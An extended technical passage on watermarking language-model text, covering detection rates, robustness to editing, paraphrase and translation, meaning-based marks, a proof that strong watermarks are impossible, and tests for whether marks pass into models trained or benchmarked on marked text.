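A detector catches about half of the passages whose average total equals the threshold. The first text reaches that average at roughly 95 tokens and the second at about 2,400. Longer texts are easier to detect because the signal grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the noise grows only with the square root of that number. A text with half the signal per token therefore has to be about four times as long to be detected equally often.

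Real text often leaves little choice of next token. In *HeavyWater and SimplexWater*, Tsur, Long and colleagues (2025) single out coding as a particularly hard case for watermarks. On a poster about the same work, Tsur and colleagues report that a single token has a probability above one half in over 90% of next-token choices.

Code is also repetitive. Sander and colleagues found that 34% of positions repeated an earlier window in long reasoning texts that models wrote while solving programming problems, compared with 16% for general questions. A detector that counts each window once would have about 660 usable scores in 1,000 tokens of the programming text.

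Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee proved that predictable text is a bigger problem for textGrain than for Gumbel-max. In an unedited text of n tokens, Gumbel-max remains detectable as n grows, provided the chance that the model writes something other than its most likely token shrinks more slowly than 1/n. TextGrain, with a fixed number of columns, needs that chance to shrink more slowly than 1/√n. At 10,000 tokens, 1/n is 0.01% and 1/√n is 1%, but these figures describe a trend in very long texts and are not cut-offs for a particular document. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee also constructed a distortion-free scheme with the same entropy loss that stays detectable where textGrain does not, so the weakness comes from textGrain's finite table rather than from the idea of a budget.

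### Detection rates on unedited text

In OpenAI's tests, with a 1% false-positive target, textGrain detected about 80% of psychology passages at 200 tokens and about 95% at 400. The rate at 400 tokens would have been about 98% if all the passages had been equally predictable, which suggests that some gave the model much less choice than others. The European Code makes watermarks compulsory above 200 tokens, a length at which textGrain misses about one passage in five even on a favourable subject. OpenAI describes the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower", and Rijo found no percentages in the text of its announcement. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) calls text watermarks and their detectors "early technologies with significant limitations".

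TextSeal detected its watermark in 63.3% of answers to 6,000 questions in English, Arabic, Chinese, Hindi and Japanese, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The answers came from GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and averaged about 150 tokens. This detection rate is hard to compare with OpenAI's because the passages were shorter and the false-positive limit was ten times stricter. Li Xiang warns that settings tuned for textGrain in English will not carry over directly to Chinese, so the psychology figures may not hold in other languages.

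Meta's evaluation of TextSeal2 is the best source for a comparison under equal conditions, although TextSeal2 is Meta's own product and Meta had to rebuild textGrain from OpenAI's description. All rates below are at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and the prose columns compare the schemes when their answers are equally varied.

| Scheme | Prose, 200 tokens | Prose, 200 tokens, with speculative decoding | Code, 256 tokens |
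|---|---|---|---|
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% | 55% |
| textGrain (Meta's version) | 89% | 67% | 46% |
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% | 39% |

The top three schemes are too close to separate in the first column, where the margins of error are two to four percentage points. The type of text affects detection much more than the scheme does. TextSeal2 detects its mark in nine out of ten prose answers but in little more than half of the longer code answers. On competition mathematics problems, it detected the mark in only 41% of answers after 2,048 tokens, the best result of any scheme.

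Speculative decoding is a common way to speed up a model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them at once and replaces the first one it rejects. In the older schemes, the replacement comes from a different key or fresh randomness, which weakens the mark. OpenAI's method for combining textGrain with speculative decoding did better, at 84%, but generated 5% fewer tokens per round. Outsiders usually cannot tell whether a provider used speculative decoding for a given answer, so a laboratory detection rate may be too high for the same company's public service.

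### What the detector needs

To read a Gumbel-max mark, a detector needs the secret key, the tokenizer, the window length and the function that produces R. It doesn't need the prompt or the model that wrote the text. A second language model can estimate how open each choice was, so that the detector can give more weight to the open ones. This weighting improved detection of 200-token answers by 4 to 23 percentage points in the TextSeal2 tests. But at the speeds measured for the original TextSeal, one machine would take about 81 days to scan a trillion tokens without the weighting and more than three and a half years with it.

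The function that produces R uses the tokenizer's ID numbers rather than the words. TextSeal multiplies each token's ID by a large prime number, adds the key, and scrambles the result. Suppose a provider's new tokenizer gives "overcast" a different ID or splits it into two tokens. A detector that uses the new tokenizer on an old text will compute unrelated values of R, and the total will look like chance. The provider can still read the watermark in the old text if it has kept the old tokenizer and key.

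Marked text scored with the wrong key is statistically identical to unmarked text, so the result doesn't show whether another key would have worked. The software developer Tim Bray points out in his blog post *Text Watermarking* (2026) that the key is the only thing a provider has to keep secret. If a provider deletes a retired key, nobody will be able to read the marks made with it, even in perfect copies of the text.

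*Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier design that uses the key to produce a long sequence of random numbers. The detector looks for where the text lines up with this sequence. This makes the mark more tolerant of edits, but the detector still needs the key, and the distortion-free guarantee holds only up to a maximum amount of generated text.

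A provider that keeps all its old keys still has a problem, though a smaller one, because each extra key adds another chance of a false alarm. If it has changed its key every three months for five years, testing an unmarked document against all 20 keys at a false-positive rate of 1% each would produce a false alarm about 18% of the time. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the provider would have to test each key at 0.05%, which would lower a detection rate of 80% to roughly 45%. Recorded capture dates would help here too, by ruling out every key introduced after the document was captured.

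## Text watermarks after editing, paraphrase and translation

When someone changes one word in a marked text, the new word's score is meaningless, and so are the scores of the next few words, because their windows include the new word. Suppose Claude wrote "most home policies do not cover flood losses from rivers" and the blogger changes "flood" to "storm". With a three-token window, "storm", "losses", "from" and "rivers" now score like unmarked text, even though Claude wrote the last three.

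If an editor replaces a random fraction r of the tokens and the window is k tokens long, a token's score survives only if that token and the k tokens before it are all original. The share of the signal that remains is therefore about (1-r)^(k+1), a formula Sander and colleagues credit to a 2026 paper by Georgios Milis and others. With a three-token window, replacing 10% of the tokens leaves 66% of the signal, and replacing 25% leaves 32%.

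The random variation in the total score stays the same, so a 400-token text with a quarter of its tokens replaced holds only about as much evidence as 40 untouched tokens.

### OpenAI's synonym test

OpenAI tested textGrain on 400-token passages after replacing some words with synonyms. 樊 reports that detection fell from 92% to 66% when 10% of the words changed and to 17% when 25% changed. The table compares these results with the formula's predictions, which are back-of-envelope estimates and do not come from OpenAI.

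| Words replaced | OpenAI's result | Predicted, two-token window | Predicted, three-token window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% (fitted) | 92% (fitted) |
| 10% | 66% | 65% | 55% |
| 25% | 17% | 23% | 13% |

The estimate assumes scores follow a bell curve. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detection threshold is 2.33 standard deviations above the average for unmarked text. A 92% detection rate means the average marked passage scores 3.73 standard deviations above that same average. If the watermark uses a two-token window, replacing 10% of the words reduces this distance to 73% of its original value, or 2.72 standard deviations. About 65% of marked passages would still score above the threshold.

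The estimate is weak evidence that textGrain uses a two-token window, because it fails for a system whose window is known. Sander and colleagues used a three-token window in their reconstruction of textGrain, and warn that OpenAI's settings may differ. In their tests on 200-token answers, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, detection fell from 91% to 63% after random replacement of 10% of the words, and to 24% after 20%. The estimate predicts only 43% and 10%.

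This estimate is too pessimistic because it assumes that all passages are equally easy to detect. A passage that gave the model many open choices starts far above the detection threshold, so it can lose a lot of signal and still be detected. If the strength of the mark varies between passages by about as much as the detector's noise, a three-token window predicts results of 66% and 18% for OpenAI's test, almost exactly what OpenAI found. That makes a three-token window more plausible than a two-token one, but it isn't conclusive. Synonym replacements are not random, since they tend to fall on descriptive words, where the model had the most choice and the mark was strongest, and hardly ever on words like "of".

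A watermark survives better when the changes are grouped together than when they are scattered. With a three-token window, replacing one block of 100 tokens in a 400-token text spoils 103 scores and leaves 74% of the signal, while scattering 100 replacements leaves 32%. By the simple estimate, about two thirds of the block-edited passages would still pass, compared with the 17% that OpenAI measured for scattered synonyms. People often edit by cutting or rewriting whole sentences, so OpenAI's test may be harsher than ordinary editing that changes as many words.

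The blogger's edits to the flood-insurance paragraph are of this kind. Suppose the paragraph had ten 20-token sentences and, like OpenAI's psychology passages, an 80% chance of detection before editing. Cutting one sentence and rewording another would lower that chance to about 60%. Cutting one sentence and changing 20 words scattered through the rest would lower it to about a third.

### Shorter windows and stronger marks

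With a shorter window, each edit removes less of the watermark. A watermark with no window would lose only the changed words, but it would have to favour the same list of words in every context. By the simple estimate, it would still be detectable in 85% of passages after 10% of the words changed and in 68% after 25%.

te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026), in *WoE Wrote It?*, use a fixed list of this kind in mixture-of-experts models, which are divided into many small sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. They train a few secret sub-networks to favour the listed words. The detector runs a suspect text through the provider's copy of the model to see where those sub-networks would have acted, and checks the words that follow. Before any attack, it found the mark in 92.5% of texts on average, at a false-positive rate of 1%. Edits can probably still cause extra damage, because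 changing a word may change which sub-networks process the words after it.

The fixed list raised the models' perplexity, a measure of how poorly they predict text, by 14%, but lowered their benchmark scores by only 0.4%. It also gives outsiders more chances to work out which words are on it, because it favours the same words everywhere.

Providers can instead make the original watermark stronger, so that more of it survives editing. When Sander and colleagues raised the strength of TextSeal2, detection rose from 64% to 71% on text with 10% of its words changed. A stronger watermark also makes the model's answers less varied.

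### The limit for heavily edited text

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied watermarked text in which editing, paraphrase or mixing with human writing has left only a small fraction of the tokens marked. They asked how quickly that fraction can shrink as texts get longer before no detector can find the watermark.

If the model had plenty of choice throughout a text of n tokens, both textGrain and Gumbel-max watermarks stay detectable only if the surviving fraction of the mark shrinks more slowly than 1/√n. For more predictable text, textGrain needs more of the mark to survive. In a 10,000-token text where the model departed from its most likely word 10% of the time, the limits correspond to a surviving fraction of about 10% for textGrain and 3% for Gumbel-max. With a three-token window, scattered replacements would reach the textGrain limit at 44% of the tokens and the Gumbel-max limit at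 58%. Like the figures for unedited text, these are trends rather than cut-offs.

Gumbel-max has this advantage only with a better test than adding up the scores. With the simple sum, its limit is the same as textGrain's. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee propose a test that checks for an excess of high scores at several levels and works when the amount of editing is unknown. For textGrain with a fixed table size, the sum already reaches the limit, but its miss rate falls more slowly with text length than that of the best possible test. A provider could adopt a better test without changing the watermark, so the improvement would also apply to text that is already online.

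### Paraphrase by another model

A model that paraphrases a passage changes its words, word order and sentence structure, leaving few tokens with both their identity and their window intact. Sander and colleagues had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta, paraphrase the same 200-token answers. Their version of textGrain fell from 91% to 5%, and no scheme they tested, including their own, exceeded 7%.

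A detection rate of 5% after paraphrasing is still 50 times the false-positive rate, but the published average does not show whether part of the watermark survived in every text or only in a few. If every paraphrase kept an equal share of the watermark, a 5% rate would mean that between a quarter and a third of the signal had survived, and a text of roughly 1,000 tokens would have an even chance of detection. But the same rate could come from a few answers that the paraphraser hardly changed, with no signal left in the others. In that case, thoroughly paraphrased text would be no easier to detect if it were longer.

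Older results were more encouraging. In 2023, researchers testing the green-list scheme found that people who paraphrased a text usually left fragments of the original wording, which preserved some of the watermark. After strong human paraphrasing, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000. Researchers at the time also used DIPPER, a model built for paraphrasing, as a standard test. The 800-token figure and DIPPER are now mainly of historical interest, because general-purpose chatbots paraphrase well and watermarks have changed. Leftover wording still explains how a watermark can survive paraphrasing, but the phrases that remain are often names and technical terms, where the original model had little choice of words and so left little signal.

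A paraphrase can also add a new watermark. If someone asks Claude to reword a ChatGPT answer, Anthropic's detector may find a strong mark while OpenAI's finds almost nothing. An investigator who took Claude's mark as evidence of where the ideas came from would name the wrong model.

### Translation and summaries

Translation replaces nearly every token, so a detector has almost nothing to score except names and numbers. Translating the text back into the original language does not restore the watermark, because the translator chooses among many possible wordings without using the watermark key. The result is in effect a paraphrase. Rijo quotes OpenAI's explanation that text needs different treatment from images because of "how easily it can be rewritten, translated, or edited".

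Whether a watermark survives summarising depends on how the summary is made. A program that copies four 20-token sentences from a 400-token article keeps the pattern within each sentence, except in the first three tokens, whose windows have changed. This leaves 68 useful scores out of 80. By the simple estimate, detection would fall from 92% to about 18%, mostly because the text is shorter. When a chatbot summarises the article in its own words, paraphrasing weakens the signal further, and I expect practically no detections from the original mark.

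Translation and summarization are common, and people don't usually do them to remove watermarks. For example, a news site that translates its articles for foreign readers, or shows a short summary above each one, removes the watermarks from those versions but not from the original page.

### Marked passages in human writing

Adding human text around a watermarked passage leaves the passage's scores intact but adds noise to the total. If the document is ten times as long as the passage, the signal-to-noise ratio falls to about a third, because noise grows with the square root of length (the square root of ten is about 3.2). A detector that would find a 400-token passage 92% of the time when testing it alone would succeed about 13% of the time when testing the whole 4,000-token document.

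TextSeal's detector therefore also searches for marked sections. It starts by testing short stretches of the document, then repeatedly doubles their length, moving along by half a stretch at a time. With a shortest stretch of 50 tokens, a 10,000-token document needs about 800 tests. With so many tests, each has to meet a much stricter threshold, or some stretch of human text would pass by chance. The detector then reports where the most significant stretches are. Sander and colleagues found that this search still detected the watermark confidently at tenfold dilution, when tests on the whole document failed.

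Because its threshold is stricter, a local search helps much more with long passages than with short ones. For a mark as strong as textGrain's, the simple estimate suggests that a local search would find a 1,000-token passage in a 10,000-token document about three quarters of the time, compared with a third for a whole-document test. It would find a 400-token passage in a 4,000-token document about 20% of the time, compared with 13% for the whole-document test.

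Someone preparing training data could use the locations to remove watermarked sections, but an unmarked section may still be text from the same model that somebody edited more heavily. Li Xiang told 樊 that a watermark can help trace text but cannot show what proportion of it a person wrote.

### Marks based on meaning

Paraphrasing changes words but preserves meaning, so some researchers have put the watermark in the meaning of whole sentences. SemStamp, a 2024 method, uses an embedding model, which converts each sentence into a list of numbers so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. It divides the possible lists into regions and uses the key and the previous sentence to determine which regions count as "green". The generator tries to produce a next sentence that falls in a green region, and the detector counts how many sentences do. A light paraphrase usually leaves a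 sentence in the same region.

However, SemStamp still has a window, now one sentence long. In *AliMark*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2026) found that this makes it fragile when a paraphraser splits or merges sentences. They had GPT-3.5 paraphrase 500 web texts, and most came back with a different number of sentences. GPT-3.5 paraphrasing cut SemStamp's detection rate from 91% to 22%, at a false-positive rate of 5%. Deleting 20% of the sentences at random lowered it to around 50%. The formula for tokens explains much of the drop from deletion, because only 80% of the original sentences remain and only 80% of those still follow their original predecessor.

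AliMark removes the dependence on the previous sentence. Its key includes a long secret sequence of bits, divided into one block per sentence. For each sentence, the generator writes several candidates and computes each one's bits by comparing its embedding with a set of secret directions. It then picks a candidate whose bits match the next block, or the closest one if none match. If a block has three bits and all combinations are equally likely, one candidate in eight will match on average.

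To read the mark, the detector creates alternative versions of the text, each with one pair of neighbouring sentences merged or one sentence split in the middle. For a ten-sentence text, this gives 20 versions, including the original. The detector aligns each version with stretches of the secret sequence of different lengths, allowing for missing and extra sentences, and keeps the best match. Its threshold has to account for the number of attempts, because the best of many matches will look good even for unmarked text. Li and colleagues report that AliMark beat earlier methods under most of the paraphrasers they tested, with the largest gains against strong ones such as DIPPER and GPT-3.5.

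*PostMark* (2024) adds a watermark to finished text. An embedding model picks a set of words based on the text's meaning, and a language model works them into the text. A paraphrase has nearly the same meaning, so the detector should pick nearly the same words for it, and paraphrasers tend to keep words that fit the subject. In tests with five language models and three datasets, *PostMark* was more robust to paraphrase than the eight methods it was compared with. It doesn't need probabilities from the model that wrote the text, so an outside company could use it to mark another company's output.

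Semantic marks take much more computation to run than token marks. AliMark generates several sentences for each one it keeps, and PostMark needs a second language model to edit every answer. Methods that mark whole sentences also have few chances to add evidence, since a 400-token text might contain only 20 sentences. Sander and colleagues left semantic marks out of their TextSeal comparisons because the extra embedding models make them harder to deploy. The large providers' marks described so far all act on individual tokens, so the low survival rates of token marks under paraphrase are the relevant ones for text that is online now.

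Meaning-based watermarks could in principle survive translation too, if the embedding model assigns similar numbers to a sentence and its translation. They will not survive a summary that merges ten sentences into two.

### A proof that strong watermarks are impossible

Hanlin Zhang, Benjamin Edelman and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that, under two assumptions, strong watermarks are impossible. A watermark is strong if an attacker with limited computing power cannot erase it without seriously lowering the quality of the output. The result covers marks in meaning as well as in words, and it holds even if the attacker knows nothing about the key or the method.

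The assumptions concern what the attacker can do:

- The attacker can judge whether a text is still a good answer to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from any good answer to practically any other in a reasonable time.

The proof then follows from the detector's low false-positive rate. After enough changes, the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers to the prompt, whatever the original was. The attacker made that choice without the key, so the result is no more connected to the key than a text by someone who never used the model. A detector that often flagged such results would also flag many unwatermarked texts. The team tested the approach on three text watermarks and removed all of them with only a minor loss of quality.

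The second assumption is easier to dispute. It is plausible for an essay on flood insurance, which has an enormous number of good versions, each only a phrase different from some others. It is less plausible for a short program or a proof, where a small change usually breaks something and there may be no way to get from one good version to another through small edits. But such texts also leave the generator little choice, so their watermarks are weak to begin with. The first assumption has become safer since 2023 because cheap models now judge writing fairly well.

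The attacker must also find it easier to judge and adjust text than to write it from scratch. Someone who has an equally good unmarked model can use that instead, and no watermark can prevent it. Other cryptographers have proved that a watermark can be unremovable if the attacker knows too little about what high-quality text looks like. The two results do not conflict because they apply to different attackers.

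The theorem does not show how much of a watermark survives ordinary editing, because an editor who fixes a few sentences stops long before the text becomes a random choice from all good answers.

### Whether easy removal makes text marks useless

The blogger Goedecke argues that text watermarks "can be trivially removed". The evidence supports him when someone wants to remove the watermark from a single document. In Meta's test, one pass through a three-billion-parameter paraphraser, small enough to run on an ordinary laptop, removed nearly every detectable mark.

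The argument is much weaker for text whose publisher has no reason to hide its origin. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* argues that a realistic aim is to make evasion harder, so that most content from popular models remains identifiable, and predicts that watermarks will be of limited use when the stakes are high. A commenter on *Is text watermarking a lost cause?*, a LessWrong discussion, points out that a court, a threatening letter and an internal rule require different standards of proof. Filtering a training set is closest to the internal rule, because a single mistake does little harm.

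How well marks work for that purpose depends on how people edit. In a hypothetical example, half of the 400-token marked posts on the web are unedited, 30% have a tenth of their words replaced with synonyms, 15% have a quarter replaced, and a chatbot has paraphrased the remaining 5%. At OpenAI's detection rates, and counting the paraphrased posts as lost, a detector would find about 68% of all the posts, and most of those it found would be unedited. The published tests alter every text by the same amount, so they don't show how common each level of editing is in practice.

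An investigator may be able to estimate how much a watermarked text was edited without seeing the original. Sander and colleagues combined keys with windows of two to ten tokens in one watermark. Edits break long windows first, so the fraction of tokens replaced can be estimated from how quickly the signal weakens from the shortest window to the longest. In a pool of 1,000 answers, the method estimated 4.5% when the true figure was 5%, and 11.7% when it was 12%. It was much less accurate for individual 200-token answers, where the typical estimate was 5.9% when 12% of the tokens had been replaced.

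The long windows also make the mark more fragile. With 12% of the tokens replaced, the detector found 33% of 200-token answers, compared with 58% when both keys used a three-token window. A provider would have to accept weaker detection on single documents to get a better count of marked text in large collections. The method also assumes that word changes are scattered, and paraphrased texts keep too little signal for it to measure.

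## Whether a mark passes into a model trained on marked content

A watermark's key influences which words appear in marked text, so it can also influence the next-token probabilities of a model trained on that text. Suppose Claude's key favours "losses" after "not cover flood", and a developer trains a student model on thousands of Claude's answers about insurance. The student learns to give "losses" a slightly higher probability after those three words, whether or not the developer knows about the watermark.

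Distortion-free watermarks can also pass into a student model trained on marked text, because under any single key the same window of preceding words always makes the same next words more likely. If that window is common in the training data, the student learns the preference.

Sablayrolles and colleagues coined the term "radioactivity" in 2020 for images altered to leave a trace in any classifier trained on them. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary text watermarks have a similar effect on language models. The trace is usually too weak to find by running the normal detector on a few of the trained model's answers. The watermark key determines which words are favored after each window of preceding words, and the choices for different windows are unrelated, so a model that learns what follows "not cover flood" learns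 nothing about what follows "not cover fire". A tester therefore has to focus on windows that were probably in the training text and pool a great many of them.

### The test, step by step

The tester needs the key, so it will normally be the teacher's provider or someone working with it. If the tester also has the student's weights (its parameters), the test works as follows:

1. Collect text that carries the teacher's watermark, ideally the text that the student may have trained on.
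2. Feed this text to the student and record, at every position, the token to which the student gives the highest probability.
3. Score the predicted token with the key, using the preceding tokens of the marked text as the window. Ignore the token that actually comes next in the text.
4. Skip any window that has already occurred in the same text. Across all texts, count each pair of window and predicted token only once.
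5. Add up the scores and compute the probability that a student with no exposure to the key would score at least as high.

In the flood-insurance sentence scored earlier with Gumbel-max, "losses" had an R of 0.82 and "damage" 0.40. The test adds 1.71 to the total if the student predicts "losses" and 0.51 if it predicts "damage". Each prediction from an unexposed student adds 1 on average. A single prediction of "losses" is not evidence of exposure, since the word is natural there.

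Suppose a green list covers half the vocabulary, so an unexposed student predicts green tokens 50% of the time, and training on marked text has raised this to 51%. Over 10,000 scored predictions, the excess is two standard errors, which chance alone would produce about once in 44 tries. Over 100,000 predictions, it is 6.3 standard errors, or about one chance in eight billion. A tiny p-value can therefore come from a tiny bias, and it does not measure how much marked text the student was trained on.

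### How the test can produce false evidence

Language models often copy phrases from earlier in a text. If an answer contains "not cover flood losses" twice, almost any model will predict "losses" the second time, even if it was never trained on marked text. Because the key favours "losses" there, the test would count the copying as evidence of training. Skipping windows that have already appeared prevents this.

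The error is large if the tester doesn't correct for it. Sander and colleagues tested models that had not trained on any marked text, using a million scored tokens. A valid test should give p-values that average 0.5 on such models. When they counted each pair once but did not exclude windows from the context, the average was below 10^-30 for tests on the model's answers and 0.053 for tests that used its weights. When they also excluded those windows, the averages were 0.42 and 0.46.

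Some watermarking methods can also cause the test to give a false positive. WaterMax writes several drafts of a passage and keeps the one that best matches the key. Fernandez and colleagues ran the test with about 100,000 tokens of WaterMax text on a model that had never trained on it, and got a p-value of one in a million. With two versions of the green-list method, the p-values were 0.93 and 0.76. The words in the draft WaterMax keeps match the key by chance, and another competent model predicts many of the same words, so its predictions match the key too. A dataset owner who makes several marked versions of a text and publishes the one with the strongest mark would have the same problem.

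The key is a third source of error, because any fixed key favours some common phrases by chance. Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a key that makes 50.5% of the tokens in unmarked text green instead of 50%. In a test on a million tokens, that difference would be ten standard errors, which would look like overwhelming evidence of a mark. Counting each pair once helps, because a common phrase then counts no more than a rare one. Fernandez and colleagues also tried 50 keys on 100 unmarked texts and kept the one that performed best. But those texts contain only about 20,000 tokens in total, too few to reliably detect a shift of half a percentage point, so this check alone can't validate a million-token test.

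The best protection against false positives is to run the same test on models that cannot have trained on the marked text. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) uses such models to establish what scores to expect by chance, in a setting where several parties train a model together without sharing their data. A tester can also repeat the test on the suspect model with keys that nobody has used for marking.

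### Testing without the weights or the training text

In their 2024 experiments, Sander and colleagues compared four levels of access. The teacher model, a seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, generated 100,000 pairs of instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a green-list watermark that used a two-token window. The researchers then fine-tuned the student, a Llama 1 model of the same size, on mixtures of marked and unmarked pairs.

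| What the tester has | With the marked text the student trained on | With other marked text from the same teacher |
|---|---|---|
| The student's weights | p below 10^-30 when 1% of the training text was marked | p below 10^-5 when 5% was marked |
| Only the student's answers | p below 10^-10 when 1% was marked | About 10% had to be marked for a p-value near 10^-5 |

A tester without the weights can't read the student's top prediction at each position and has to score its written answers instead. Sander and colleagues prompted the student with marked instructions and scored a token only if its window occurred in the teacher's marked text but not in the prompt. After 75,000 scored tokens, the p-value was about 10^-12 with this filter and 10^-8 without it. They generated about 1.5 million tokens and scored 600,000, which takes roughly 10,000 queries or more.

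Without the training text, the tester uses fresh marked text of a similar kind, hoping it shares many windows with what the student learned from. This works much less well if the tester guesses the wrong kind. In another experiment, where the student trained on marked English text, English prompts gave a p-value below 10^-50, while prompts in four other languages gave values between about 10^-8 and 10^-2. A tester who doesn't know the language can try several and combine the p-values using Fisher's method.

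Many real cases would fall between the table's two columns, because a provider may have logs of everything it sent to a suspicious customer without knowing which answers the customer used for training. In tests with access to the student's weights, 5% of the student's training text was marked. The typical p-value was about 10^-6 when only 0.1% of the logged text had been in the training set, and about 10^-16 when 5% of it had been. The logs are therefore worth having, though the European Code limits how long signatories may keep them.

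Methods that don't use a watermark are more limited. Membership inference, which looks for signs that a model has trained on a particular text, worked in these experiments only when the tester had both the model's weights and precise knowledge of the training text.

### Distilling a reasoning model

Distillation often uses a teacher's reasoning traces, the long worked solutions that a reasoning model writes before its final answer. In the TextSeal paper, Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve 5,000 mathematics problems, once without a watermark and once under each of three watermarks that used a three-token window. They discarded traces that were wrong, unfinished or repetitive, which left 1,991 to 2,408 in each of the four sets, and fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Qwen model on each set.

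The test was set up to make detection as easy as possible. It used the student's weights and the exact traces the student had trained on, and every trace in a marked set carried the watermark. After repeats were removed, the test covered between 1.4 and 2.2 million scored predictions for each watermark.

All three marks left a clear trace. For TextSeal, the lowest p-value was 3.7 × 10^-110, from a version of the test that gives more weight to positions where the student had more choice. Without the weighting, it was 2.1 × 10^-84. An appendix table lists a much weaker weighted result for TextSeal, about 10^-36, as well as 10^-25 for plain Gumbel-max and 10^-14 for SynthID-Text. Any of these would rule out chance if the test is sound, but I would not use the exponent of the first figure as a measure of how well TextSeal works. By my calculation, even a p-value of 2.1 × 10^-84 over that many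 tokens requires an average score only 1.2% to 1.5% higher than chance.

The same table has no p-value for the control student, which trained on unmarked traces. This gap matters because a test this sensitive would also pick up a small bias in the key, though the team did check its keys on unmarked text in advance.

The watermarks did not make the traces worse for training. The student solved 64.5% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K before training, 75.5% after training on unmarked traces, and 79.9% after training on TextSeal traces. A developer who distils a marked teacher would therefore see nothing unusual in the student's results.

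Plain Gumbel-max left the strongest signal per token when the student models trained on equal amounts of data. It came second in the main comparison because it often made the teacher model loop, so fewer of the teacher's outputs passed the quality filter and the students had less data to train on.

### What makes the trace stronger or weaker

The trace a mark leaves in a model grows with the share of marked text in the training data and with how closely the model fits that text. In 2024, Sander and colleagues varied how they fine-tuned a model on entirely marked text. Each time, they scored only 10,000 predictions, using the model's weights and fresh marked text.

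| Fine-tuning | Typical p-value |
|---|---|
| Standard: 7 billion parameters, three passes over the data | 10^-32 |
| One pass over the data | 10^-21 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 10^-58 |
| 13 billion parameters | 10^-33 |
| Small add-on layers trained instead of the whole model | 10^-11 |

Model size made little difference across the sizes tested, which span a narrow range compared with the models in use. The last row matters more in practice because developers often train small add-on layers to save money.

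A longer window makes the trace much weaker. With Gumbel-max and 30,000 scored tokens from the student's answers, the typical p-value was 10^-47 for a one-token window, 10^-18 for two tokens and 10^-3 for four. Any particular sequence of tokens is rarer when it is longer, so it appears less often in the student's training data and is less likely to recur in the text being tested.

Later training on clean text weakens the trace without removing it. After fine-tuning a student on data that was 10% marked, Sander and colleagues fine-tuned it again on conversations written by people. The typical p-value rose from 10^-15 to 10^-8, which corresponds to a fall of only about 30% in the underlying bias. Scoring twice as many tokens would roughly make up for this, but the tester can't keep adding tokens indefinitely, because new windows that the student learned from eventually run out.

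A provider can also design its mark to leave a stronger trace in a student model. An ordinary green list raises the score of every green token by the same amount, including tokens the student would almost never write. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) uses a small stand-in for the unknown student and adjusts each token's score in proportion to the probability the stand-in gives that token. If the stand-in gives a token probability q, and all green tokens together probability L, the token's score rises in proportion to q(1-L) if it is green and falls in proportion to qL if it is red.

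Suppose "damage" (50%) and "claims" (15%) are green, while "losses" (25%) and "repairs" (10%) are red. L is then 0.65. The adjustments are +0.175 for "damage", +0.053 for "claims", -0.163 for "losses" and -0.065 for "repairs", and each is then multiplied by a chosen strength. Most of the adjustment goes to words that the student is likely to learn.

On GSM8K, this method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for a green-list watermark, with the teacher equally accurate. That is a clear improvement, but still far too weak as evidence to accuse a company of copying. The method also changes the teacher's word probabilities, which the large providers' distortion-free schemes avoid.

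### Full pretraining and marked benchmarks

Fine-tuning sets are small, and student models usually train on them several times. In pretraining, marked text is a much smaller share of a much larger collection. The best evidence on pretraining comes from work on benchmark contamination, where test questions get into a model's training data and inflate its score.

*Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) proposed marking a benchmark before releasing it. The researchers had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model reword questions with a green-list watermark, using a separate key for each benchmark. They tested this on ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge, which contain school science questions, and on 5,000 questions from MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The rewording mostly left models' scores and rankings unchanged. One small model's MMLU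 score rose from 38% to 42%, but it rose equally when the rewording carried no watermark.

The team then pretrained one-billion-parameter models from scratch on ten billion tokens, replacing a few of the 10,000 training batches with the marked questions and their answers.

| Batches of benchmark text | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.13 |
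| 4 | p = 0.001, score up 4 points | p = 0.06, up 3 | p = 2 × 10^-6, up 5 |
| 8 | p = 3 × 10^-6, up 10 | p = 3 × 10^-5, up 10 | p below 10^-12, up 10 |
| 16 | p below 10^-12, up 18 | p below 10^-12, up 25 | p below 10^-12, up 24 |

Four batches are 0.04% of the training run, so a very small share of marked text can leave a trace in pretraining. The team added the last benchmark batch no later than three quarters of the way through the run, and the trace remained after the model trained on at least 2,500 more batches of ordinary web text.

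This does not mean that a provider could detect 0.04% of its text in somebody's web crawl. The tester had the model's weights and the exact questions, and the model trained on every question at least four times. Claude's paragraph on flood insurance might appear in a crawl once, among trillions of tokens, and nobody would know which of Claude's paragraphs to test. I expect the trace to be far weaker there, but its strength can't be estimated from this experiment.

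The p-value followed the inflation of the score more closely than it followed the number of exposures. Models with 135 million, 360 million and one billion parameters needed 16, 8 and 4 batches respectively to gain about six points on MMLU, and the p-value for each was then around 10^-5. This helps a benchmark's owner, who mainly wants to know whether a score is trustworthy. Sander and colleagues overstate the result when they call the p-value an upper bound on the probability that a model is uncontaminated, because that probability also depends on how common contamination is, as it does with single documents.

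Longer windows helped in this experiment, unlike in the fine-tuning results. With 16 batches, ARC-Easy gave a p-value of 10^-6 with no window, 10^-26 with one token and 10^-39 with two. The share of green predictions was 53% each time, but the tests scored 5,000, 28,000 and 47,000 predictions respectively, because each different window counts only once and a small benchmark contains few different short ones.

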